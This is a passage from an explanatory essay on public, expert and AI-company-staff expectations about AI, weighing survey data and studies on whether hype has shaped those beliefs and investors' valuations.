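AI experts are much more hopeful than the public. In another Pew study, published in April 2025, 56% of AI experts but 17% of the public thought AI would be good for the United States over the next twenty years. Almost two thirds of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, compared with 39% of the experts. The public may know less about AI, but the two groups also have different things to lose. The spread of AI makes an AI researcher's skills more valuable, but may not do the same for a call-centre worker's.

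Anthropic compared its own staff with the public in *The AI expectations gap*, published in October 2026. Among employees who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. When asked in August what AI could already do, the two groups largely agreed, so most of their disagreement was about how to extrapolate from it.

The staff have seen unreleased models and know more about what is coming. They also own shares in the company, and people who expect little of AI rarely apply to work there. The survey can't show which explanation is right, or whether several are. Both groups answered before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, which might have changed some minds among the public.

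### Did hype produce these beliefs?

In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then jumped to 52% in 2023 and has stayed near there. ChatGPT was released in November 2022. It was a real advance that millions of people tried, but it also drew enormous publicity, and Pew's figures can't show which of the two changed people's minds.

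Media messages can shift beliefs about AI, at least on a small scale. In an experiment published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich showed different headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's survival made people more worried about catastrophe, without making them less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. But the experiment measured opinions soon after people had read a few headlines, and a headline about a danger isn't hype if the danger is real.

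The best evidence that hype can move investors comes from the dot-com boom. Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau studied 95 companies that changed to an internet-sounding name in 1998 and 1999. The companies' shares beat the market by about 74% over the ten days around the announcement, and those that did little business online gained about as much as the rest. A new name is almost no evidence of future profits, so promotion must have raised these prices by itself. However, these were mostly small companies, so the study is weak evidence about Alphabet or Anthropic, whose accounts thousands of analysts read.

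Neither study tests whether promotion has pushed today's expectations of AI above what the evidence supports. To test this, researchers would have to ask people for dated, checkable predictions, vary or at least measure how much promotion they had seen, and wait for the results. The outcomes so far don't suggest that hype led the public to expect too much. Todd found that ordinary people, like most forecasters, had expected less progress than occurred. Investors' expectations will take longer to judge, because a share price depends on profits many years ahead.
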